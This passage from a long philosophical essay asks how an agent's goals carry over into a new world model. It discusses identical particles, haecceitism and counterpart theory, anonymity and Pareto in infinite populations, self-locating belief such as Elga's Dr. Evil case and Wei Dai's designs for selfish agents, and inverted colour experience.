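| Fermions | 1: one in each | 1 |

The difference grows with the number of particles. Ten labelled particles can occupy two boxes in 1,024 ways, and all ten are in the same box in only two of them, a chance of about 0.2%. Ten bosons can occupy the boxes in 11 ways, so the chance is 2/11, or about 18%.

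Quotienting the classical model would merge the two states with one particle in each box, but the merged state would keep their combined probability of 1/2. The result would still differ from the boson model, which counts that state only once. Classical physics works equally well whether we record which particle is where or only how many are in each place, as the philosopher Nick Huggett has pointed out, so its success doesn't show that the labels mean anything.

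### Why "this electron" has no counterpart

A function ψ(*x*₁, *x*₂) describes the quantum state of two particles, and its squared size gives the probability of finding them at the places *x*₁ and *x*₂. Permutation invariance is the principle that swapping particles of the same kind never changes the probability of any observation. For two particles, only two kinds of state satisfy it. Swapping *x*₁ and *x*₂ either leaves ψ unchanged (bosons) or reverses its sign (fermions), and the sign disappears when we square. If *a* and *b* are the states of a single particle in box A and box B, the state with one particle in each box is

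[*a*(*x*₁)*b*(*x*₂) ± *b*(*x*₁)*a*(*x*₂)] / √2,

with a plus for bosons and a minus for fermions. If we put *a* in place of *b*, the version with the minus is zero everywhere, so two fermions can't share a state.

In this formula, the labels 1 and 2 are each attached equally to both boxes. Permutation invariance also restricts what we can measure, since swapping the labels must leave a physical quantity unchanged. The number of particles in A meets this condition, but the swap turns "particle 1 is in A" into "particle 2 is in A", so the agent's goal doesn't correspond to any physical quantity.

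The agent could look for a replacement goal that stays the same when the particles are swapped. For two bosons, averaging the old goal over the swap gives 1 if both are in A, 1/2 if one is, and 0 if neither is. The agent would then gain by moving a second particle into A, which made no difference under the old goal. "At least one particle is in A" is also invariant under the swap, but doesn't reward moving a second particle there. As with "opposite the box" and "one room clockwise of the lamp", the right choice depends on why the designer wanted the particle in A.

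### What kind of thing is an electron?

Philosophers disagree about what permutation invariance implies. The oldest view is that quantum particles are not individuals. The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared two electrons to identical twins, Mike and Ike, neither of whom could ever say which one he was. "Even in principle one cannot demand an alibi of an electron!" he wrote. On this view, we can count particles but not name them, just as a bank balance of two pounds has no first pound and second pound. Logicians have developed a theory of "quasi-sets" for collections that have a size but no order.

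Steven French argued in 1989 that particles could still be individuals with a restricted range of states. Two labelled quantum particles in two boxes have four independent states, three of which are symmetric and one antisymmetric. Under the laws, particles that start in a symmetric state stay in symmetric states, and likewise for antisymmetric ones. On this view, the counts of three and one show which states the particles can reach, not that the particles lack identities. The drawback is that French and Michael Redhead had already argued that two bosons or two fermions share all their physical properties, including their relations to each other. Whatever makes them individuals must then be something that physics doesn't describe.

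Saunders tried to avoid this by using relations. Two electrons can be in a state in which their spins are opposite along every direction, although neither has a definite spin. Each electron has the opposite spin to the other, and nothing can have the opposite spin to itself, so there must be two of them. Philosophers call such objects weakly discernible. Muller and Seevinck (2009), in *Discerning Elementary Particles*, extended the argument to bosons, although *Indistinguishability* (2016) still finds a real difficulty with elementary bosons. According to *Discerning "indistinguishable" quantum systems* (2014), the earlier proofs used mathematical predicates with no physical meaning, but the proofs can be repaired by using the particles' positions and, if necessary, momenta.

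Critics reply that the argument is circular, because a relation between two things presupposes that there are two things. *Identical quantum particles as distinguishable objects* (2019) makes the related objection that the argument works only if we already assume the labels in the formulas refer to particles.

A newer approach drops that assumption and distinguishes particles by their properties. For example, a physicist can tell an electron in a laboratory from one in the Andromeda Galaxy. The statement "one electron is here and one is there" is unchanged by the swap, so permutation invariance allows it. This method can always distinguish two fermions, and it fails for bosons only in special cases, such as when they share a state. However, the same state of two fermions can be divided into two particles in infinitely many incompatible ways, with no general rule for choosing among them.

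None of these views makes "keep electron 1 in box A" a usable goal. If electrons are not individuals, there is no electron 1. If French is right, the goal is meaningful, but no measurement could show whether the agent had achieved it. Saunders's relation holds in both directions, so it guarantees that there are two electrons without singling out either one. The newer approach supports a different goal, "keep the electron that is now in box A there", which works as long as the walls keep the electrons apart. If the electrons escape and collide, there is usually no fact about which of the outgoing ones was originally in A.

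### Adams's argument for thisness

We can ask whether the identity of an individual, such as a ring or a person, is something over and above its qualities. Haecceitism is the view that two complete possibilities can differ solely in which individual plays which role. The name comes from "haecceity", or thisness, the property of being one particular individual. Adams (1979), in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, contrasts thisness with "suchness", which is any property we could express without names or words like "this". Suchnesses include being a homeowner, but not owning a particular house.

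Adams first argues that two individuals can share every suchness. He imagines that he has an almost exact twin in a matching part of the universe. Their lives differ only in one nightmare at age 27, in which Adams's dragon has ten horns and his twin's has seven. They are clearly two people. Adams's dragon could also have had seven horns, and they would still have been two people, since they were already two at 22, before anything distinguished them.

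Adams imagines a universe containing only two exactly similar globes, Castor and Pollux, which both last forever. Castor could have ceased to exist while Pollux carried on, or the other way round. A complete description of the qualities would be the same in both cases, since one globe ceases to exist and the other continues. But for someone living on Castor with an exact twin on Pollux, the difference is between being annihilated and the twin being annihilated. Adams concludes that these are different possibilities and that no list of qualities explains the difference.

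### Lewis's cheaper substitute

David Lewis wanted to keep such possibilities without accepting thisness. In his theory, each individual exists in only one possible world, and what could have happened to you depends on your counterparts, individuals sufficiently like you. He later allowed a person to have several counterparts in the same world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) explains. For example, a firstborn twin can have the second-born as a counterpart, so the actual world also represents the possibility that the firstborn was born second.

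On this approach, the globes example has one world in which one globe stops and the other continues. Both globes are counterparts of Castor, so that world represents both the possibility that Castor stops and the possibility that Castor continues. An agent that adopted this approach would attach utilities to a world together with a choice of counterparts, so it could prefer one possibility to the other without believing that there are two worlds.

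The approach is controversial. Boris Kment argues that it handles chances and claims about what would have happened badly, and an agent needs both to make decisions. *Haecceitism and counterpart theory* argues that Lewis's theory is committed to haecceitism after all, but that this is harmless.

### Dasgupta's case against individuals

Dasgupta (2009), in *Individuals*, compares thisness to absolute velocity, the speed at which something moves through space itself. He argues that every physical theory of the past 400 years makes individuals redundant and undetectable. If we launch an object called Peter from a slingshot, its path depends on its mass, shape and other properties. Paul, a different object with the same properties, would follow the same path, so the laws don't depend on which object we launch.

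Suppose we try to build a detector whose dial swings to the right when it faces one particular chair and to the left when it faces anything else. If we swapped the chair for another with exactly the same properties, nothing else would change, so the dial would still swing to the right. No amount of research could make the detector tell the two chairs apart unless the laws of physics are very different from what we think. Dasgupta concludes that, other things being equal, we should prefer a theory without basic individuals. His own theory, generalism, describes the world using only general facts, such as that there are two chairs in a room.

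One objection is that we often know which chair is in front of us, because it is the one we sat in yesterday. Dasgupta accepts that we know this. But believers in basic individuals think there is a further fact about which individual has been there on both days, and we can't detect that fact. *Identifying Primitive Individuals* (Wörner 2024) defends basic individuals against Dasgupta's argument.

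If a designer rewards an agent for returning "the same ring", the reward can depend only on evidence of the ring's history, such as camera footage that follows it from the wedding to the present. A sensor cannot respond to the ring's thisness, its property of being that particular ring.

### Rings, people and history

Most people would not accept a duplicate of a person they love, or a replica of their wedding ring, as a replacement. This seems to be a preference about thisness. The usual reply is that the person and the ring have a history with us that the copies lack, and that this history is a qualitative difference.

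To test this reply, suppose Castor and Pollux are inhabited planets with exactly matching histories, so history can't distinguish them. On each planet lives a woman called Ann who is married to a man called Ben. The table compares four changes.

| Change | Is there a qualitative difference? | Does it seem to matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy replaces a wedding ring | Yes, only the original was at the wedding | Yes |
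| The two Bens secretly change planets one night | Yes, both men have made a journey | Yes, to both Anns |
| The Ben on Pollux dies instead of the Ben on Castor | No | Yes, to both Anns |
| The two Bens have had each other's thisness since birth | No | It is hard to see why |

History explains the preference in the first two cases but not in the third, where the two Bens have exactly similar pasts. "The man Ann married" fits both of them, since both women are called Ann. The Ann on Castor can pick out her husband only as the man who married *her*, and she has an exact twin too. An observer equally connected to both planets would have no reason to prefer one Ben's death to the other's.

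The fourth case suggests that thisness is not what Ann cares about either. If it were, she should be upset to learn that her husband had always had the other Ben's thisness, although this would change nothing about him or their marriage. Graeme Forbes argues that such differences are unintelligible. He asks us to suppose that everything is as it is, except that the steel tower in Paris is a different tower. A post called *anti haecceitism and personal concerns* (2011) objects that thisness could still matter morally, since haecceitists think it makes each of us who we are, and anyone who is partial to their friends already cares who is affected. That is a fair reply to the claim that thisness could not matter. But Ann's preference in the third case can be specified by reference to her own position alone, and in the fourth case her position gives her no basis for a preference.

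Adams himself says we have no reason to believe that exact duplicates with exactly matching surroundings exist. So in practice, an agent can usually identify a ring or a person by history, as long as its new model records the past.

### Anonymity

Many moral theories require us to ignore who is who when we judge how good a world is, a requirement economists call anonymity. Under anonymity, if we rearrange the same welfare levels among people, the new world is exactly as good as the old one. Ann may prefer that her husband survive rather than a stranger, but an anonymous ranking treats the two deaths as equally bad.

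In a finite population, anonymity is compatible with Strong Pareto, the principle that a world is better if some people are better off in it and nobody is worse off. Ranking worlds by total welfare satisfies both. With infinitely many people, the two principles contradict each other, as Luc Van Liedekerke showed in 1995. This contradiction may apply to our universe. *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell 2018) argues that current cosmology gives us good reason to think that the universe may contain infinitely many people.

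Worlds A and B contain the same infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In A, every even-numbered person has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. In B, only every fourth person has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. Rearranging the welfare levels turns A into B. The levels of persons 2, 4, 6 and so on go to persons 4, 8, 12 and so on, and the zeros of persons 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on go to persons 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, skipping every fourth person. Everyone gives up one welfare level and receives one, so anonymity implies that A and B are equally good. But persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in A, and nobody is worse off, so Pareto implies that A is better.

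The conflict arises because Pareto compares each person's welfare in one world with the same person's welfare in the other, whereas anonymity ignores who is who. In a finite population, this difference causes no conflict, because rearranging people's welfare levels can't make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

### Weaker kinds of impartiality

One way to avoid the contradiction is to allow only rearrangements that affect finitely many people. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, review what is known about this weaker principle, called finite anonymity. Some rankings of all worlds satisfy both finite anonymity and Pareto, but nobody can write one down explicitly. If there are enough possible welfare levels, no function that assigns a number to each world can satisfy both.

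Finite anonymity also permits rankings that depend on the order in which we list people. One such ranking adds up welfare person by person and favours the world whose running total stays at least as high. Let world C give 1 to every odd-numbered person and 0 to everyone else. The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, … for C and 0, 1, 1, 2, … for A, so C ranks higher. If we swap the numbers of persons 1 and 2, persons 3 and 4, and so on, A ranks higher.

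Goodman and Lederman prefer a principle they call permutation invariance, like the principle in physics. It requires that if one world is at least as good as another, this must still hold after we rearrange people in the same way in both. Anonymity instead compares a world with a rearranged version of itself. The agent on the endless line showed a similar difference, because a shift changed its utilities but not its preferences.

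When we swap only two people, permutation invariance gives the same result as anonymity if the two worlds are comparable: they are equally good. Suppose the swapped world were better than the original. Permutation invariance preserves this ranking when we apply the swap to both worlds, so the original would also be better than the swapped world, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't apply to the rearrangement that turns A into B, because repeating it never returns everyone to their original welfare levels.

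Permutation invariance is consistent with Pareto, but Askell showed that the two together leave some worlds incomparable. Goodman and Lederman give a short proof, which we can apply to A, B and C:

1. Suppose A is better than C. Swapping each odd-numbered person with the next person in both worlds turns A into C and C into A, so C is also better than A. This is a contradiction, and the same argument rules out C being better than A.
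2. Suppose instead that A and C are equally good. A is better than B by Pareto, so C is better than B.
3. Now swap person 1 with person 4, person 3 with person 8, person 5 with person 12, and so on, in both worlds. This turns C into B and B into C, so B is also better than C, which is another contradiction.

A is therefore neither better nor worse than C, nor equally good. Askell shows that such incomparability is widespread, even between worlds that contain different people. Her argument relies on Pareto, transitivity (if one world is at least as good as a second and the second as a third, the first is at least as good as the third), and two principles that together replace permutation invariance. She defends all four and gives up the claim that any two worlds can be compared. She also argues that this creates serious puzzles about which actions are permissible, for both consequentialists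 and their opponents.

To see how much we can still compare, Goodman and Lederman subtract each person's welfare in the second world from their welfare in the first and add up the differences. The first world is at least as good as the second if the sum is zero, positive or plus infinity in whatever order we add. This ranks A above B but does not rank A and C, because a sum of infinitely many +1s and infinitely many −1s depends on the order. When each world contains only finitely many different welfare levels, the ranking compares any two worlds unless infinitely many people are better off in the first and infinitely many others are better off in the second.

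If the only welfare levels are 0 and 1, one can prove that no ranking consistent with Pareto and permutation invariance compares more worlds than this one. Proving this for other cases with finitely many welfare levels in each world requires another assumption. Suppose world A is at least as good as world B. If we average each person's welfare in A with their welfare in a third world C, and do the same for B using the same weights, the world we get from A must be at least as good as the world we get from B.

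A utility function assigns a number to every world, so any two worlds are comparable. In an infinite population, an agent whose utility function satisfies Pareto must therefore violate permutation invariance. For example, the agent could multiply the welfare of person *n* by 1/2ⁿ and add up the results. World A would then be worth 1/3 and world C 2/3. If the two people in each pair swapped numbers, A would be worth 2/3 and C 1/3. If only the numbers distinguish these people, an agent that adopts a new model without the numbers has no basis for choosing between the rival translations.

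## Translating preferences about oneself when there are exact duplicates

An indexical preference is a preference about "me", "here" or "now" that no outside description captures. Ann had one in the previous section, when she wanted *her* husband to survive rather than his exact double. A world model written from outside lists who is where, but it does not mark anyone as "me". An agent that adopts such a model has to decide which individual in it "me" refers to. If the agent has an exact duplicate, a symmetry can make two answers equally good.

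### Why no description can replace "I"

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with "John Perry" explains why he stopped only if we add that he believed he was John Perry, a belief he would again express using "I". A longer description might not pick him out. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different shop. The description would then fit someone else or nobody, but "I am making a mess" would still be true.

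"Here" and "now" work the same way. Two lost campers could agree on everything in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are beside.

Perry calls such words essential indexicals. Cappelen and Dever argued in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* describes Perry's answer to them as devastating. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are some, at least in the sense he originally meant.

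Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but nothing new about what the world is like. A believer in haecceitism could say that he had been unsure whether his world was this one or another in which the gods had traded places. Lewis answers that even a god who knew which of those worlds was his could still be unsure which mountain he was on.

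The same is true of desires. Suppose both gods want exactly the world they have, and neither cares which god he is. If one began to want the tallest mountain for himself, he would have a new desire but would not want the world to be different. A utility function that assigns one number to each world can't express this desire.

The gods are not duplicates, and no symmetry exchanges them. An agent can therefore have a model that describes every individual uniquely and still not know which individual it is. A god who saw manna leaving his own hand would know which god he was. Exact duplicates in matching surroundings can't find out this way, because whatever one sees, the other sees too.

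### Black's two spheres

Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, describes a world containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter and exactly alike, so that no description fits just one of them. In the paper's dialogue, one speaker keeps trying to pick out a sphere and the other explains why he can't. Each sphere is the same distance from a sphere just like itself, so distance does not distinguish them. Calling one of them "*a*" doesn't help, because nothing determines which one we have named. A visitor could name the sphere on his left, but his arrival would change the universe.

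Black then adds people. In one version, everything on one side of a plane has a double on the other side, including the Battle of Waterloo. One of the two Napoleons would then have his heart on the wrong side. To avoid this, Black puts the doubles on opposite sides of a central point instead, but in three dimensions that reflection also turns left hands into right hands. A half-turn about a line avoids the problem because it is a rotation.

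The sceptical speaker thinks the inhabitants of a doubled universe should believe in only one Napoleon. They could suppose that space has an unusual geometry, in which someone who walks towards his double arrives back where he started. In the terms used earlier, this would quotient the universe by its symmetry. The other speaker replies that we can sometimes verify that there are two things without telling them apart, as when two nearby magnetic poles produce a characteristic field. An agent also has a practical reason not to merge itself with its duplicate, because the merged model has no state in which only one of them gets what it wants.

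### Two duplicates and an apple

Suppose two exact duplicates sit in opposite rooms of the four-room ring, one in room 0 and one in room 2, and can't leave. Each has a red button and a blue button. The buttons control a machine in the middle of the ring that can drop an apple into either room. Each duplicate wants "me to get an apple".

An outside model describes the result as a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is 1 if the duplicate in room 0 has an apple and 0 otherwise, and *y* is defined the same way for room 2. There are two maps for "me" in this model, one that makes the utility *x* and one that makes it *y*. A half-turn of the ring swaps the duplicates, so it swaps (1, 0) and (0, 1) and leaves (0, 0) and (1, 1) unchanged. It also swaps the two maps. The goal therefore has two translations.

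Because the duplicates run the same decision process on the same inputs, they make the same choice if the process is deterministic. If the machine is also deterministic and treats the rooms alike, the result must be (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the two translations agree about both. If the machine uses chance but still treats the rooms alike, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, so the translations give the same expected utility. A duplicate choosing for itself therefore doesn't have to choose between the translations as long as everything stays symmetric. But a helper who arrives with a single apple has to pick a room, and neither the goal nor the model provides a reason to prefer one.

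The agent can treat the goal in three ways. The first is to keep the label "me" by adding a marked position to the model. Lewis finds this idea in the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote about a cat trying to escape a dog by getting onto a roof. One possible world might contain such a cat on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether the cat wants that world or fears it. Quine considered replacing worlds with centred worlds, which are worlds with a marked point. The cat wants the centred worlds in which the mark is on a cat on a roof. Lewis marks an individual instead of a point, and notes that decision theory hardly changes. Probabilities and utilities now apply to centred worlds.

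On the ring, a centred state is (*x*, *y*, *c*), where *c* is the marked room. A half-turn moves the mark along with everything else, so (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 2). The marked duplicate has an apple in both states. "The marked duplicate has an apple" therefore passes the invariance test and has one translation, like "be where the charger is". A permanent rule that "me" means the duplicate in room 0 would fail the test, because the half-turn would move the duplicates while "me" still referred to whichever one was in room 0.

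The second treatment averages over the label, giving each duplicate's version of the goal equal weight. The resulting utility, (*x* + *y*)/2, is the invariant part of both translations.

The third removes the label by merging (1, 0) with (0, 1), so the model records only how many duplicates have an apple. The selfish goal has no counterpart in this model, so the agent needs a new goal about both duplicates. It could choose the average, the total or "both have an apple", all of which are invariant.

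To compare the treatments, suppose that if both duplicates press red, the machine tosses a fair coin to decide which of them gets an apple. If both press blue, there is a 40% chance that both get an apple and a 60% chance that neither does.

| Goal | Utility if only one has an apple | Expected utility of red | Expected utility of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marked duplicate has an apple | 1 or 0, depending on the mark | 0.5 | 0.4 |
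| Average over the duplicates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both have an apple | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A selfish duplicate presses red. So does a duplicate that cares about the average chance of an apple across the two, because each duplicate's chance equals that average. A duplicate that wants both to have an apple presses blue.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The duplicates could choose between the buttons without estimating which room they were in. But if red always sent one apple to room 0, a selfish duplicate would need to know how likely it was to be in that room.

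*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) examines this kind of uncertainty. Dr. Evil is on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies, and he does not care what happens to duplicates.

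Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. This follows from a general principle of indifference. You should give two centred worlds equal credence, or degree of belief, if they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals can't tell their situations apart. The principle does not require you to take seriously the idea that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world.

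Elga's argument is about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they make a duplicate of him whatever the result. Both wake up the next morning. Elga makes three claims about what Al's credence in heads should be when he wakes:

1. It should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the researchers would have made the duplicate either way.
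3. It should still be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By the second and third claims respectively, "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a 90% chance, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". So Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

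To defend the third claim, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up. Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate does if it lands tails. Someone who trusted his memories of being Al would wake up certain of heads. Elga thinks this certainty is a mistake, because Al knew that someone with those memories would wake up however the coin landed.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that the argument is circular, because we can justify this step only if we already accept the principle of indifference. A short calculation supports them. Let *q* be Al's credence that he is Al, and suppose that it does not depend on the coin. After learning the information in the third claim, his credence in heads should be

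0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)).

This equals 10% only if *q* is 1/2. If *q* were 0.9, it would be 50%. Elga could reply that if whoever woke up always concluded "heads", that conclusion would be wrong nine times out of ten. But this reply counts the duplicate's mistakes as heavily as Al's, which is already a form of indifference.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more generally that indifference principles usually treat uncertainty, where we don't know the odds, as risk, where we do. He also argues that they tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases.

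Elga is uneasy that, on his view, the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with brains in vats that have the same experiences as he does, and arranging for them to be tortured if they surrender. With 98 such brains, he would be 98% confident that he was one of them and only 1% confident that he was the Force's duplicate, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil could then make millions.

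Justifying equal credences for the duplicates on the ring takes a weaker principle than it does in the Dr. Evil case. Dr. Evil is on the moon and his duplicate is in a laboratory, so no symmetry connects their situations. On the ring, a half-turn exchanges "I am in room 0" and "I am in room 2", so any rule that ignores the names of the rooms and gives each possibility a definite credence must give each 1/2. Weatherson's distinction between risk and uncertainty is still a reason to doubt that the duplicates need a definite credence. If red always sends the apple to room 0, the ring is no longer symmetric and this argument does not apply, but Elga's principle still gives 1/2.

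### Armstrong's theory

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) tries to find the right decision without first calculating such probabilities. He applies his theory to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and make her forget any earlier awakening. He concludes that the right decision depends on how much she cares about her other copies and whether they share goals. He claims only that following the theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

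Changing the number of duplicates on the ring shows why attitudes matter. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and the ring holds one copy if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Without knowing the result, each copy can trade *p* apples for a ticket that returns one apple if the coin landed tails. If the copies accept the trade, the single copy loses *p* apples after heads, and each of the two copies gains 1 − *p* after tails.

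- Copies that care about their total gain expect −*p*/2 + 2(1 − *p*)/2 = 1 − 3*p*/2, so they should buy if the price is below 2/3.
- Copies that care about their average gain expect −*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2 = 1/2 − *p*, so they should buy only if the price is below 1/2.

A selfish agent that decides before the toss, and expects to be only one of the copies, has the same limit as the copies that average. But a selfish copy that treats its own existence as evidence for tails, and so gives tails a probability of 2/3, should pay up to 2/3. So we have to choose between total and average if we remove the label "me", and settle a dispute about probability if we keep it. The choice between total and average made no difference when there were always two duplicates.

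### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, considers how to build a selfish agent and describes three designs:

- The agent's utility depends on what it perceives. An example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise a reward signal.
- The agent's utility depends on the world and never changes, but its definition contains a detailed description of the agent. This suits updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.
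- The agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one.

An agent of the first kind keeps the label "me", because it values what happens at its own sensors. An agent of the second kind can't express a selfish goal on the ring, because every description of one duplicate also fits the other. An updateless agent that ranks whole worlds can't refer to "me", so it has to care about both duplicates or use an arbitrary name. An agent of the third kind also cares about both, because the duplicates have seen the same things.

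Dai doubts that people could be agents of the second kind, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replies that a pointer would be enough. A number giving a position in a computer's files refers to the same data as long as it stays on the same machine, but may refer to something else on another machine. If selfishness works this way, copying an agent also copies its pointer, and the two identical pointers refer to different individuals. Lewis makes a similar point about a madman called Heimson who thinks he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson and Hume can have the same belief, "I am Hume", although only Hume is right.

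### After one different observation

Suppose a lamp now flashes red in one room and green in the other. The cause must be chance or something outside the ring, because symmetric deterministic laws could not produce the difference. Each duplicate can now describe itself without the word "me". Both "the one who saw red gets an apple" and "the one who saw green gets an apple" pass the invariance test. This solves the translation problem for each duplicate, but the two now have different goals and may compete for an apple. They also have different inputs, so they no longer have to make the same choice. The helper with one apple is no better off, because the original goal did not specify a colour.

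A single observation can also reverse a selfish agent's preferences. In an example from another comment on Dai's post, someone is about to copy an agent. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other. Before the copying, the agent thinks it is equally likely to become either copy.

| Goal | Before copying: take 1 / give 2 | The copy that chooses: take 1 / give 2 |
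|---|---|---|
| Pleasure for the marked individual | 0.5 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average over the copies | 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Total over the copies | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

Before the copying, the selfish agent hopes that whichever copy gets the choice will give, but a selfish copy that gets the choice will take. The agent therefore already has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent. Dai's third design has the same problem, because only one copy observes the offer, and that copy then stops caring about the other. Dai says that the first and third designs are not reflectively consistent, meaning that such agents would choose to change how they decide.

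Averaging avoids the reversal, but an agent that averages can never put its own interests ahead of its duplicate's, even if the two go on to live very different lives. This is a serious loss if the original preference was really selfish.

An agent of the third kind would protect its current values by freezing them, which would turn it into an agent of the second kind. If it freezes them after the copying but before the offer, it will care about both copies, but if it waits until after the offer, it will care only about the copy that chooses. Dai points out that a person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to undo the changes. Someone who undid all of them, back to before their first observation, would no longer be selfish. Dai does not know which response is right. A designer who plans to copy a selfish agent should decide beforehand whether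 the copies will share a goal, because afterwards each copy may have a selfish reason to reject a shared goal.

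## Translating preferences about experience: inverted colours and inverted pleasure

The duplicates in the previous section had exactly the same experiences, but two people might behave in exactly the same way and have different experiences. When one looks at a tomato, she might have the experience that the other has when he looks at grass. Both learned as children to call tomatoes red, so talking about colours would not reveal the difference. This thought experiment is called the inverted spectrum, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces it to John Locke. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences.

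Suppose an agent designs artificial eyes, and its goal is for a blind patient to experience red when she faces a tomato. Its model represents colour experiences as points in a space, with similar colours close together. If a symmetry of this space swaps red and green, the goal has a rival translation, "experience green when she faces a tomato". The number of rival translations depends on the symmetries of colour space.

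### The symmetries of colour space

In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, Palmer uses the science of colour vision to work out which inversions we could detect. He begins with Newton's colour circle, which arranges the strong colours of the rainbow around most of its rim. People with normal colour vision agree about which colours are similar. For example, they all find red more like orange than like green.

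Reversing the rainbow reflects this circle about the diameter through 550 nanometres, roughly the middle of the visible range. Someone with reversed experiences would experience purple where others experience red, and cyan where others experience yellow. The reflection preserves distances on the circle, so this person would make the same similarity judgements as everyone else.

But we could detect a reversed rainbow by asking people which colours look pure and which look like mixtures. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, whereas one shade of red has no trace of any other colour, and there are also pure shades of yellow, green and blue. To someone with a reversed rainbow, the colours that look pure would be the ones we all call orange, purple, cyan and yellow-green.

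Eight symmetries of the circle preserve both similarity and purity: four rotations (including the identity) and four reflections. Most of them fail when we add the other two dimensions of colour, saturation and lightness. Strong yellows are lighter than strong blues, so anyone who saw yellow as blue would call it the darker of the two, unless black and white were swapped as well. According to Palmer, three possible inversions remain:

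- Red and green swap.
- Blue and yellow swap, and so do black and white.
- All three pairs swap.

These are only approximate symmetries. If we treat them as exact and add the identity, the counting formula gives the following.

| Experience the agent should produce | Symmetries that leave it unchanged | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1 | Orange, yellow-green, purple, blue-green |
| Red | 2 | Red, green |
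| Yellow | 2 | Yellow, blue |
| Middle grey | 4 | Middle grey |

Colour words might break the remaining symmetries. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay found that languages draw their basic colour words from a small shared set. English has eleven, including "orange", "purple" and "pink", but no basic word for yellow-green, blue-green or light green. If these words follow natural divisions in experience, someone with red and green swapped should find it strange that we have basic words for what look to her like yellow-green and blue-green, but none for what look like orange and purple. Palmer doubts that she would still find this strange after a lifetime of using the ordinary words.

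Some people may actually experience red and green swapped. The visual system distinguishes red from green by comparing signals from two of the eye's three types of cone cell, the long-wavelength and medium-wavelength cones. One genetic variant puts the medium-wavelength pigment in both of these types, and another puts the long-wavelength pigment in both. Either variant alone causes red-green colour blindness. In 1996 Martine Nida-Rümelin argued that a person with both variants would have the two pigments swapped, and so would have normal colour discrimination but inverted experiences. Nobody has identified such a person, and the argument assumes that the brain doesn't adapt to the swapped pigments as it develops.

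### Cohen's and Hoffman's replies

Functionalism is the view that an experience is a red experience because of its role, meaning its causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states. An undetectable inversion would be a counterexample, because two experiences would have the same role but feel different. If colour space has no symmetries, functionalists can hope that no such inversion is possible.

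Cohen, in *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999), objects to this defence, arguing that Palmer's constraints leave many transformations open and that the asymmetries are accidents of the human visual system. Functionalism is a claim about experience in general, so even a merely possible creature with a perfectly symmetric colour space would be a problem for it.

The second objection matters less for translating a goal, because an accidental fact can still serve as an anchor. The light in room 0 of the ring didn't have to be there, but it still gave every goal about the rooms a single translation. If yellow is lighter than blue for all of the agent's patients, the agent can use that fact to tell the two apart.

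Hoffman goes further in *The scrambling theorem* (2006), claiming to prove that any one-to-one scrambling of colour experiences is logically possible, whether or not colour space is symmetric. He illustrates this in *Consciousness and the Interface Theory of Perception* with Jack and Jill. Jack has a red experience of tomatoes and a green experience of limes, and Jill has the reverse, but both call tomatoes "red" and limes "green".

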